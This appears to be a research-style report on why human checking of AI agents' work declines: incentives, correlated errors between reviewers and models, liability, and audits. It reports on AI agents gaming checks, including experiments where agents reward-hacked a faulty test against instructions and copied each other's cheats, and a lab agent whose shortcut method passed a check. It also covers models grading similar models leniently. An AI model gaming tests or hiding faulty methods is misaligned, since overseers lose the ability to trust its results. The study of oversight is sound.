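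An audit with planted errors only works if the errors resemble the severe failures the company is worried about. Reviewers who catch every planted typo may still miss a command that deletes customer records. They may also check more carefully because they know about the audit. One programmer said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and checked more thoroughly afterward. This extra care is a benefit if the audit continues indefinitely, but a short audit may overstate how well reviewers check in ordinary weeks. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the work goes live.

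### A second pair of eyes

Adding a second reviewer helps most when people miss errors at random. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors at random, both will miss only 1%. Li and colleagues tested whether misses are random by having people search for the letter T among Ls and showing them each display twice. When the letters were clear, missing a T the first time didn't predict missing it the second time. But when the letters varied in contrast against a noisy background, people tended to miss some of the same targets again.

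The researchers also tried guiding people's attention around the noisy displays. This reduced the repeated misses when the guidance was based on the letters' locations, but made no difference when it wasn't. For an agent's work, the equivalent might be a tool that points reviewers to untested requirements instead of just reminding them to be careful.

Silent defects in code are probably more like the faint letters. Participants in the programming experiment missed the hardest defect 92% of the time. Even if two reviewers missed it independently, both would fail about 85% of the time, and they may well fail together if neither thinks of the right test. A company could check whether its reviewers miss the same errors by giving two of them the same planted errors. If each misses 40%, both should miss about 16% if their mistakes are independent. The closer that overlap is to 40%, the less the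 second reviewer adds.

The way a company combines reviewers' judgements also matters. When each student missed 51% of the rare cancerous cells, taking a majority vote made the results slightly worse. Epping and colleagues explain why with a simple formula. If each of three people has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

When each reviewer has less than a 50% chance of catching an error, a majority vote of three independent reviewers is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer. For example, if each has a 49% chance, the majority catches the error 48.5% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop the work, the three reviewers would catch about 87% of such errors. They would also stop more good work, so the rule makes most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.

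## How can sensible individual choices leave too little checking overall?

A reviewer who could catch a severe failure may have little reason to look for it, because the person who spends time on a check often bears only a small part of the loss it prevents. As a result, an organisation can do too little checking even when everyone in it judges the AI correctly.

### Who makes the effort and who bears the loss

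Take the $3 check from the running example, which catches 80% of severe failures. Suppose a severe failure costs the firm $100,000 but costs the worker who let it through only $1,000, perhaps in a lost bonus. Leaving ordinary errors aside, and treating the $3 as a cost to whoever is deciding, the check pays when the failure rate *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{3}{0.8 \times \text{loss}}$$

Checking is worthwhile for the worker only if severe failures occur more than about once in 267 tasks, but the firm wants the check if they occur more than about once in 26,700. When the failure rate is between these two levels, skipping the check is rational for the worker but harmful to the firm.

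The agent in the running example fails severely once in 10,000 tasks, well inside this range. Each check saves the firm $8 on average and the worker $0.08. Checking all 2,500 tasks in a year would take $7,500 worth of the worker's effort to avoid an expected personal loss of $200.

A small improvement in an agent can leave the firm worse off, because workers may stop checking its output. Suppose an agent fails severely once in 200 tasks. A check is then worth $4 to the worker, which is enough for the worker to make it, and the failures that checks miss cost the firm an average of $100 per task. If the agent improves to one failure in 300, a check is worth only $2.67 to the worker, who stops checking, and the firm's expected loss rises to $333 per task. The loss doesn't fall back to $100 until the agent fails only once in 1,000 tasks. If the agent improves further, the firm is better off than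 it was at the start, even though nobody checks.

The same gap can exist between a firm and its customers. If a severe failure also does customers $900,000 of harm that the firm never pays for, the check is worth making overall until the failure rate falls to about 1 in 267,000. The firm will still want to stop at 1 in 26,700.

### Small differences and sudden jumps

In practice, workers also decide whether to use the AI at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model both decisions together. The worker chooses $d$, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and $s$, the effort that goes into checking the result. Both run from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The probability that the task succeeds is

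$$P = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the worker's own success rate, $p_a$ is the AI's, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance of catching an AI error with effort $s$. The three terms cover tasks the worker does alone, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker catches and corrects.

The worker's cost is the effort of doing, checking and redoing work:

$$\text{cost} = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big[C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\big]$$

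$C_w$ is the cost of doing the task by hand, $C_a$ the cost of running the AI (usually close to zero) and $C_v(s)$ the cost of checking. The worker and the institution weigh success and cost differently:

$$U_W = b_W P - \ell_W(1-P) - \text{cost}, \qquad U_I = b_I P - \ell_I(1-P) - \xi\,\text{cost}$$

Each $b$ is a benefit from success, each $\ell$ is a loss from failure, and $\xi$ is the share of the worker's cost that the institution bears. The worker chooses $d$ and $s$ to maximize $U_W$, and that choice determines $U_I$.

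For any given checking effort, $U_W$ changes linearly with $d$. If delegating a few tasks makes the worker better off, delegating all of them is better still. So the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in circumstances can switch a worker from one to the other. The worker doesn't have to be biased for this to happen, because the model assumes the worker knows all the probabilities.

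In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success adds 8 to the worker's utility and 14 to the institution's, failure subtracts 6 and 12, and the institution bears 30% of the worker's effort. A worker who can't catch any AI errors gets $4.5 - C_w$ from doing the task by hand, where $C_w$ is the effort it takes, and 3.1 from delegating it. This worker does the whole task when $C_w$ is 1.39 but delegates all of it and checks nothing when $C_w$ is 1.41. That small change lowers the success rate from 75% to 65% and the institution's utility from about 7.1 to 4.9.

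This jump depends on how laborious the task is for the worker. A small difference in checking ability triggers a different jump, from doing everything by hand to delegating everything with some checking. A worker whose cost is 1 switches once they can catch about 35% of the AI's errors with reasonable effort. Success then falls from 75% to 74%, and the institution's utility from 7.2 to 7.0. Getting slightly better at checking makes this worker slightly less useful to the institution, because delegating now saves them enough effort to be worth a few more failures.

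Checking ability matters much more among people who find the work laborious. The table applies the same illustration to two workers who are equally good at the job itself (both have a cost of 2.5) but differ in how well they catch the AI's errors.

| | Either worker without AI | Poor checker with AI | Strong checker with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors caught | – | 0% | 58% |
| Tasks that succeed | 75% | 65% | 80% |
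| Institution's utility | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

Improving the AI can lower the overall success rate. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, a worker with a cost of 1 who can't catch its errors does the work manually and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker delegates to it without checking, and overall success falls to 70%.

All of these losses depend on the AI being less reliable than the worker, because delegating to an AI that is at least as reliable can't reduce the success rate below what it was before, even without checks. This seriously limits the result now that agents outperform people at many tasks, though an agent that is more reliable on average could still be more likely than a person to fail severely. The jumps are also sharper in the model than they would be in an office. When Huang and colleagues added a small penalty that grows with the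 amount of delegation, some workers delegated only part of their work.

They also worked through records from one clinician reading medical images, as an illustration, not a test. The clinician got every finding right in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14. The AI's help cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but a clinician paid by the case might welcome trading some accuracy for speed more than a patient would.

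Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more favourable conclusion about better AI. In their model, a worker with limited capacity decides how much effort to put into each project. If the worker judges the AI correctly, better AI raises total output because the worker can spend less effort on each project and finish more of them. Better AI lowers output, over some range, only if the worker overestimates the AI and cuts effort too far.

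Even when workers have accurate beliefs, their interests differ from the firm's. The firm pays to run the AI on every project, so it would prefer fewer projects with more human effort on each. Qi and Wang suggest charging workers part of that cost, but if the AI is expensive, charging too much would lead them to avoid it. Their model supports checking less when the only loss from a failed project is the project itself. If a failed project can cost $100,000, finishing more projects with less care on each may not be worthwhile.

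### Paying people to stay vigilant

A firm could encourage more checking by paying workers for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this gets more expensive as AI improves, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may then rationally hold back advanced AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

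The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the firm pays a bonus for every task that turns out free of severe failures. With a severe failure rate of *p*, the $3 check raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by only 0.8*p*. The worker will check only if

$$\text{bonus} > \frac{3}{0.8\,p}$$

When the agent fails once in 50 tasks, the bonus has to exceed $187.50. When it fails once in 10,000, the bonus has to exceed $37,500. The firm would owe that bonus on nearly every task, to prevent an expected loss of $8.

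A fine would be much cheaper. A worker who stood to lose $37,500 for each missed failure would have the same reason to check, and the firm would pay nothing extra on ordinary days. But few employees could pay such a fine, and few would take a job that threatened one. The paradox therefore arises only when the firm can't see how much effort goes into a check and can't impose huge penalties, both of which are realistic conditions.

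Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate bonuses don't stop the required pay from rising as an agent's failure rate, *p*, falls. Their proof covers any payment that depends only on whether finished tasks are correct, including random spot checks and comparisons with other workers' answers. With a simple bonus per correct task, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. With any other rule of this kind, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, assuming workers don't mind risk. When an agent improves from one failure in 100 to one in 10,000, the first minimum rises a hundredfold, while the second only doubles. Clever pay schemes might therefore slow the rise a great deal.

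A better AI can hurt a firm by reducing human effort, according to a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020). The firm may do better with a weaker AI, or by leaving people in charge even when the AI would make better decisions. In the running example, choosing a weaker agent to keep people checking makes sense only if it is less than five times as likely to fail severely as the better one, because people who check still miss one in five of those failures.

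Yin and colleagues instead propose paying workers a bonus each time they correct a planted error. Workers can't tell which tasks contain planted errors without checking, so the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI itself fails.

If the firm plants errors in 1% of the tasks in the running example, a bonus of just over $375 for each one caught makes the $3 check worthwhile for the worker. Over 2,500 tasks, a worker who checks everything would catch about 20 of the 25 planted errors and earn about $7,500 in bonuses, which covers the cost of checking. The firm would avoid about $20,000 in severe losses, so the scheme pays for itself if planting and removing the errors costs less than about $12,500.

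This remedy is promising but untested on people. Yin and colleagues tried it on existing survey and protein data, using formulas to represent the workers' effort. They also suggest reusing real mistakes that workers corrected in the past, because these look natural, but a firm that has never had a severe failure has no severe ones to reuse.

### When colleagues stop checking

Workers also notice what other people do. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. They usually pick the option that looks best given what they have learned about the AI. Checking an answer shows them whether it is right, whereas accepting it gives them a weaker and overly favourable impression of the AI.

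Biswas then added social pressure, which made accepting an answer unchecked more attractive the more of a person's contacts had just done the same. As this pressure rose from zero to its maximum, the share of tasks that people checked fell from 29% to 0.2%. Overreliance, a score that weights unchecked answers by how wrong they were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The AI was no worse and the people were no less able, but each person who skipped a check made others more likely to skip theirs.

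Learning from colleagues didn't have this effect by itself. When the simulated people shared their experiences of the AI without any social pull, overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. Their levels of trust became more alike, but the average hardly changed, just as two people who trust the AI 60% and 80% would still average 70% if both moved to 70%. The exception was when people adopted colleagues' opinions instead of learning from their results. Overreliance then fell from 0.30 to 0.27 if the best-connected people were unusually cautious.

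Biswas tested three remedies under a moderate social pull. The last column shows regret, which is how much worse people's choices were than the best ones available.

| Remedy | Share of tasks checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Show people that colleagues are checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaken the social pull by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cut the cost of checking by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

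Making checks visible started the same process in reverse, with each person who checked encouraging others to check. Making checks cheaper tripled the amount of checking, but from a very low level, and didn't reduce regret.

The comparison somewhat favors visible checking over easier checks, because Biswas made the pull of visible checking more than three times as strong as the pull of unchecked use. When the pull of visible checking was weaker, recovery was only partial. In a separate analysis of weak AI and hard tasks, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor. Effort may therefore matter more before a habit of not checking has spread.

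Biswas did not fit the simulation to data, so the percentages aren't forecasts for any real workplace. The simulated AI was also often wrong, so checking everything made sense there. With an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, visible checking could pressure people to check work that doesn't need it. A company could test the simulation's prediction by showing some teams how often their colleagues check and leaving other teams as they are.

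### Why lost checking may not come back

If social pressure alone reduced checking, checking might recover as easily as it fell. In Biswas's simulation, at each level of pressure, people ended up checking equally often whether they started out trusting the AI or sceptical of it. Checking declined gradually, and nothing kept the group stuck at a low level.

A simplified version of the model does allow a group to get stuck. Let $u$ be the share of people who use the AI unchecked, $s$ the strength of the social pull, $c$ the advantage of being careful and $\theta$ how sharply people respond to differences between options. The group settles where

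$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(su-c)}}$$

With $\theta = 10$, $s = 0.6$ and $c = 0.3$, the share of a group's members who don't check can settle at either about 7% or about 93%, depending on where it started. In the full simulation, differences between people and tasks removed this effect.

Loss of skill is a more convincing reason for a lasting decline in checking. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators lose more of their skills as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents, and that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never become good enough to oversee the agent. An organisation could eventually have nobody who understands the work.

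The evidence that agents erode people's ability to check is still thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from self-reports or from other kinds of automation. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that doesn't show that they became worse at spotting a bad essay. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they may still adapt.

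Losing reviewers can make a decline in checking last even if skills don't fade. In the running example, the $3 check gains the firm about $12,500 a year, counting only severe failures, so a firm with a trained reviewer should keep checking. Suppose the firm lets the reviewer go, and hiring and training another would later cost $30,000. The firm would need almost two and a half years to earn that back. If it expects to replace its agent within two years, it might sensibly decide not to hire a new reviewer, although it would have been better off never dropping the check.

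Firms can reverse a decision to replace people with AI, at least where customers notice the difference. Qi and Wang mention Klarna, a payments company that said its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents and later brought human workers back. Poor service produces complaints quickly, but a firm that stops reviewing code written by an AI agent may not learn of problems for years.

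Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could make the agents themselves harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them, which would give reviewers less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens. They recommend having staff regularly do some work without AI, which would preserve skills and keep a few people's judgement independent of the agent's style.

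### Would liability fix it?

The obvious economic remedy is to make whoever decides whether to check pay for the harm. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this with an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that could harm someone else. The expert can ask an AI for advice. With probability *ρ* the AI is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise its advice is random and has a 50% chance of being correct, so the overall probability of correct advice is (1 + *ρ*)/2. The expert can then put effort into an imperfect check of whether the advice was reliable.

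If the expert is liable for the harm, they have exactly the right incentive to check. If the developer is liable, the expert has less reason to check, but the developer has more reason to make the AI accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability is better only when human checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the AI is accurate enough to do without checking.

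That conclusion supports checking less as AI improves. But in the same model, an improvement in the basic technology can lead experts to stop checking while it is still worthwhile. And if people become better at supervising AI, the developer may invest too little in accuracy.

Making developers liable can also discourage experts from using the AI. An expert who cares about their reputation may avoid it, knowing that they would have little reason to check its advice and could still be embarrassed by a bad outcome. A compromise is to make the developer liable unless the expert failed to check. A court would then need to establish whether the expert actually checked the advice, which is hard if the only record is a click on an approval button.

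In this model, the person who checks also pays when the AI fails. Inside a company, these are usually different people. If the firm in the running example had to compensate customers for all $1 million of harm, it would want the worker to keep checking until the failure rate fell below 1 in 267,000. But the worker would still lose only $1,000, and so would stop checking once the rate fell below 1 in 267. Liability can align the firm's interests with its customers', but the firm would still have to motivate its staff to check.

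A firm also can't pay more in damages than it has. A small company with $20,000 to lose will want the check only if severe failures occur more often than about once in 5,300 tasks, however large the damages a court might award. Requiring insurance could help.

Liability also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about how often an agent fails. Someone who bears a $100,000 loss but thinks the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks will value the $3 check at 80 cents and skip it, even if the true failure rate is ten times higher and the check is worth $8. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* models how manufacturers and users should share liability, and allows for users who overestimate an AI's accuracy.

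Making the worker liable for everything would close the gap only in theory. A check that catches as few failures as Anthropic's paid testers did isn't worth $3 even to someone who bears the whole loss, so the worker would rationally skip it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "liability sponges" for users who take the blame for failures they lacked the means to prevent.

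### Audits, and the power to act on them

Audits can reveal weak checking before an accident does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. If reviewers miss planted errors, the firm could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them.

These measures are easy to collect and to misuse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may try to score well on them rather than serve their purpose. For example, a reviewer who knows that the firm records review times can leave a file open without reading it.

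Auditing what the agent did is harder. Passi and Singh describe a team of five AI agents that answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a 7,230-word log. An auditor who had to read that much to check every simple answer would soon spend more time checking than the agents saved.

Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. At a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an AI agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed. On another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The researchers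 found the problem only when they examined how the agent had reached its result.

This was a laboratory test with no harm at stake, and one laboratory can't show how common such shortcuts are. But it does show that an auditor needs to know the work well enough to recognise a bad method, and needs access to a usable record of what the agent did. Passi and Singh add that people also need enough control to stop or redirect the agent in time. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to intervene.

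Reviewers may also check less carefully if they benefit from approving the work. For example, a manager who will miss a deadline if the agent's work fails review has a reason not to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend assigning review to people who don't benefit from approval and who have no targets for the volume of output.

### Firms that set their own rules

A firm that stands to lose $100,000 can make checking part of the job, whether or not its workers want to check. This is probably the strongest objection to the idea that sensible choices lead to too little checking, because firms already deal with similar conflicts of interest in accounting, safety and quality control.

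A rule works best when the firm can see whether people follow it. Huang and colleagues found that paying workers directly for visible checking led more of them to check and reduced the harm from unchecked delegation. In the running example, the firm could pay $3 for each documented check and gain $5 per task if every check were real. It would lose money if fewer than about 38% were real and the rest were perfunctory.

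In the same model, raising the worker's share of the reward for success led some workers to check and made the institution better off. In other cases, the institution gave up part of its gain for little change in behaviour. A single incentive may therefore work for only some of a firm's staff.

Some rules keep working even when people are tired or inattentive. An administrator can deny an agent permission to delete customer records with one decision, whereas reviewing its commands takes thousands of small decisions. The restriction does make the agent less useful. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work suggests another way to save attention, by using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know when to check its work.

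A firm may also look at all these options and decide to check less. If it bears the whole loss, and getting staff to check properly would cost $9 per task to prevent $8 of harm, it is right to do so. The firm would then do less checking than it would if it could see everyone's effort for free, but no less than its owners and staff would jointly choose given that it can't.

That defence doesn't cover harm to people outside the firm. Customers could pay more for a supplier that checks its agents carefully, but only if they can tell which suppliers do. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents insist on access to incident records, independent reviews and clear procedures for reporting failures. A customer who negotiates the same rights can find out, before anything goes wrong, how a supplier oversees its agents.

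## Why can one failure reach many users at once?

Thousands of firms can use the same AI model, so one fault in it can make many of their agents fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The running example has so far treated severe failures as separate accidents, which is unrealistic for AI agents. A firm may know its own odds of a severe failure exactly and still not know how many other firms would fail on the same day.

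### How users come to share a fault

A failure spreads most directly through a model that many applications share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, so a flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on it. A provider can also introduce a flaw by updating a model that was working well.

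Firms that use different models may still share tools and suppliers. Their agents may run on the same cloud service, or connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. A weakness in the service or the protocol could expose every firm that uses it.

Agents can also behave alike without sharing a supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on similar strategies without coordinating. And agents that work together can copy one another, so a fault in one may spread.

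The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but adds that empirical evidence from deployed systems is limited so far. The case for worrying therefore rests mostly on arithmetic, experiments and comparisons with ordinary software.

### The same average, a much worse year

Let each of *n* firms have a probability *p* of a severe loss in a given year, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two firms' losses. A correlation of 0 means the losses are unrelated, and 1 means that either every firm has a loss or none does. The expected number of losses is *np* whatever the correlation, but the variance is

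$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical year strays from the average. For 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of a loss, it changes like this:

| Correlation | Expected losses per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 matters when it links every firm to 999 others. It could arise if a shared fault appeared in one year out of 100 and hit about a third of the firms. About 323 firms would have a loss that year, compared with about 7 in each of the other 99 years.

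When losses simply add up, correlation doesn't change the expected total. If each loss costs $100,000, the firms together lose an average of $1 million a year with or without the correlation. Correlation matters when 323 losses in one year do more harm than the same number spread over decades, which is often true. The specialists who repair systems can't fix them all at once, and a hospital can't send its patients to the hospital next door if both have lost their records.

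### A million records of the same luck

Correlation also weakens pooled evidence. To estimate an average failure rate, *n* correlated records are worth only this many independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of just 0.001, a million tasks are worth about 1,000.

The worst case is a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred, such as a particular date or a malicious instruction. A million records from one model may all be clean for that reason alone, in which case they amount to a single observation. If the trigger has the same chance of occurring each year, the 95% upper bound on that chance after three clean years is 63%, however many tasks users completed in that time.

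Similarly, the 1,000 firms have a 90% chance of going ten years without the shared fault. If they do, their combined record would put the yearly risk at about 0.7% instead of 1%, and 10,000 firm-years of data would make that number look very precise.

### Second opinions that miss the same thing

A firm might ask a second AI to review the first one's work. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss

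$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the second reviewer catches 45% of the errors the first one missed, when the firm may have been counting on 90%.

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Engineers once hoped that versions written by separate teams would fail independently, so that three could run side by side and the majority would decide. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification for a missile-defence system. Of these, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255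 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. Programs from different universities shared some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make mistakes there even when they work alone.

Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems, written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

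Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 tests. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three failed 419 tests, the same number on which programs failed together within each of the three languages. This match suggests that the shared mistake caused those groups' failures. Voting can't fix that mistake when two of the three programs make it.

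Even if testing had found no shared failures, it couldn't have proved that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying models from different companies protects less against shared failures than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar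 between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. The measure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a similarity measure that corrects for the overlap expected from two models' accuracy. Across 130 models, they too found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

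Goel and colleagues also found that models grading other models gave higher marks to those that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. A firm that uses one model to check a similar one may therefore get lenient marks without knowing it. The finding is a correlation, since nobody has yet made a model less similar to its grader while leaving its abilities unchanged.

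*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective records to a panel of nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

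When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But on similar material, a firm that treats unanimous answers as near-certain would be wrong on about one in eleven of them.

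It is unclear whether the trend will continue, because most of these models are well behind the best ones now available and the tests used short questions instead of long tasks. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in trading decisions, but it compared only seven models. The more capable models deviated from sensible trading in more similar ways, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

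### When everyone sensibly picks the best model

Firms usually want the most accurate model, and if they all choose it, they end up using the same one. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even when the shared model doesn't fail.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, so a mistake in the ranking can affect it too. Its own evaluator would judge the remaining candidates independently and might notice a strong one whom the algorithm had ranked too low. Even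 so, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The damage can be small. In one example the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires, and in another, with three firms, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They lose nothing when the algorithm is much better than the evaluators. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing a ranking is harmless or even helpful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the losses in this kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to its overall welfare.

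Applicants may face more risk than employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if every firm had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so part of the gap comes from models correctly ranking them low.

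These hiring models show why firms could drift towards a common-cause failure. Each firm gains from choosing the most accurate model, and none of them has to account for the independence that the whole market loses. The hiring models don't include catastrophes, so they can't show how bad such a failure would be.

### People take agreement as proof

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the study of AI advice mentioned earlier, suggests that people aren't wary of AI systems that agree with one another, so shared mistakes can do more damage. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that had assessed both a car's photos and its specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. Participants still followed the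 advice more when they could see the assessments agree, and seeing them disagree didn't change what people did.

Those were two parts of one AI system, but people respond similarly to separate AIs. In the trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, players had two AI teammates, and they made 54.8% of their answer revisions because the two AIs agreed. This usually worked well. But when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of players who had the correct answer gave it up, compared with 1.7% overall.

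Agreement between two AIs is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the AIs tend to make the same mistakes. If each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. That falls to 81% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 75%, the same as for one AI alone, if they always err together. A user who sees only the two answers can't tell how correlated the errors are.

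Some disagreement among AI advisers seems to help. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five simple AI advisers, each of them right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused them, so a firm that keeps adding AI reviewers may end up with reviews its staff can't use.

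### Agents that copy a cheat

Agents' mistakes can also start out independent and then spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

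Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents who had seen a teammate's cheating accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. The cheat was the only example they could see of code that passed the test. This is a problem for human overseers, because if a check finds an error but leaves it in a shared record, other agents may still learn the error from it.

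Other measures worked better. In an experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after an honest agent had warned the team about the faulty test, and 2 did after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but most of that effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

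The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another team's experiment an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could never pass the faulty test. The percentages therefore help show how cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in ordinary work.

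### Two bad updates

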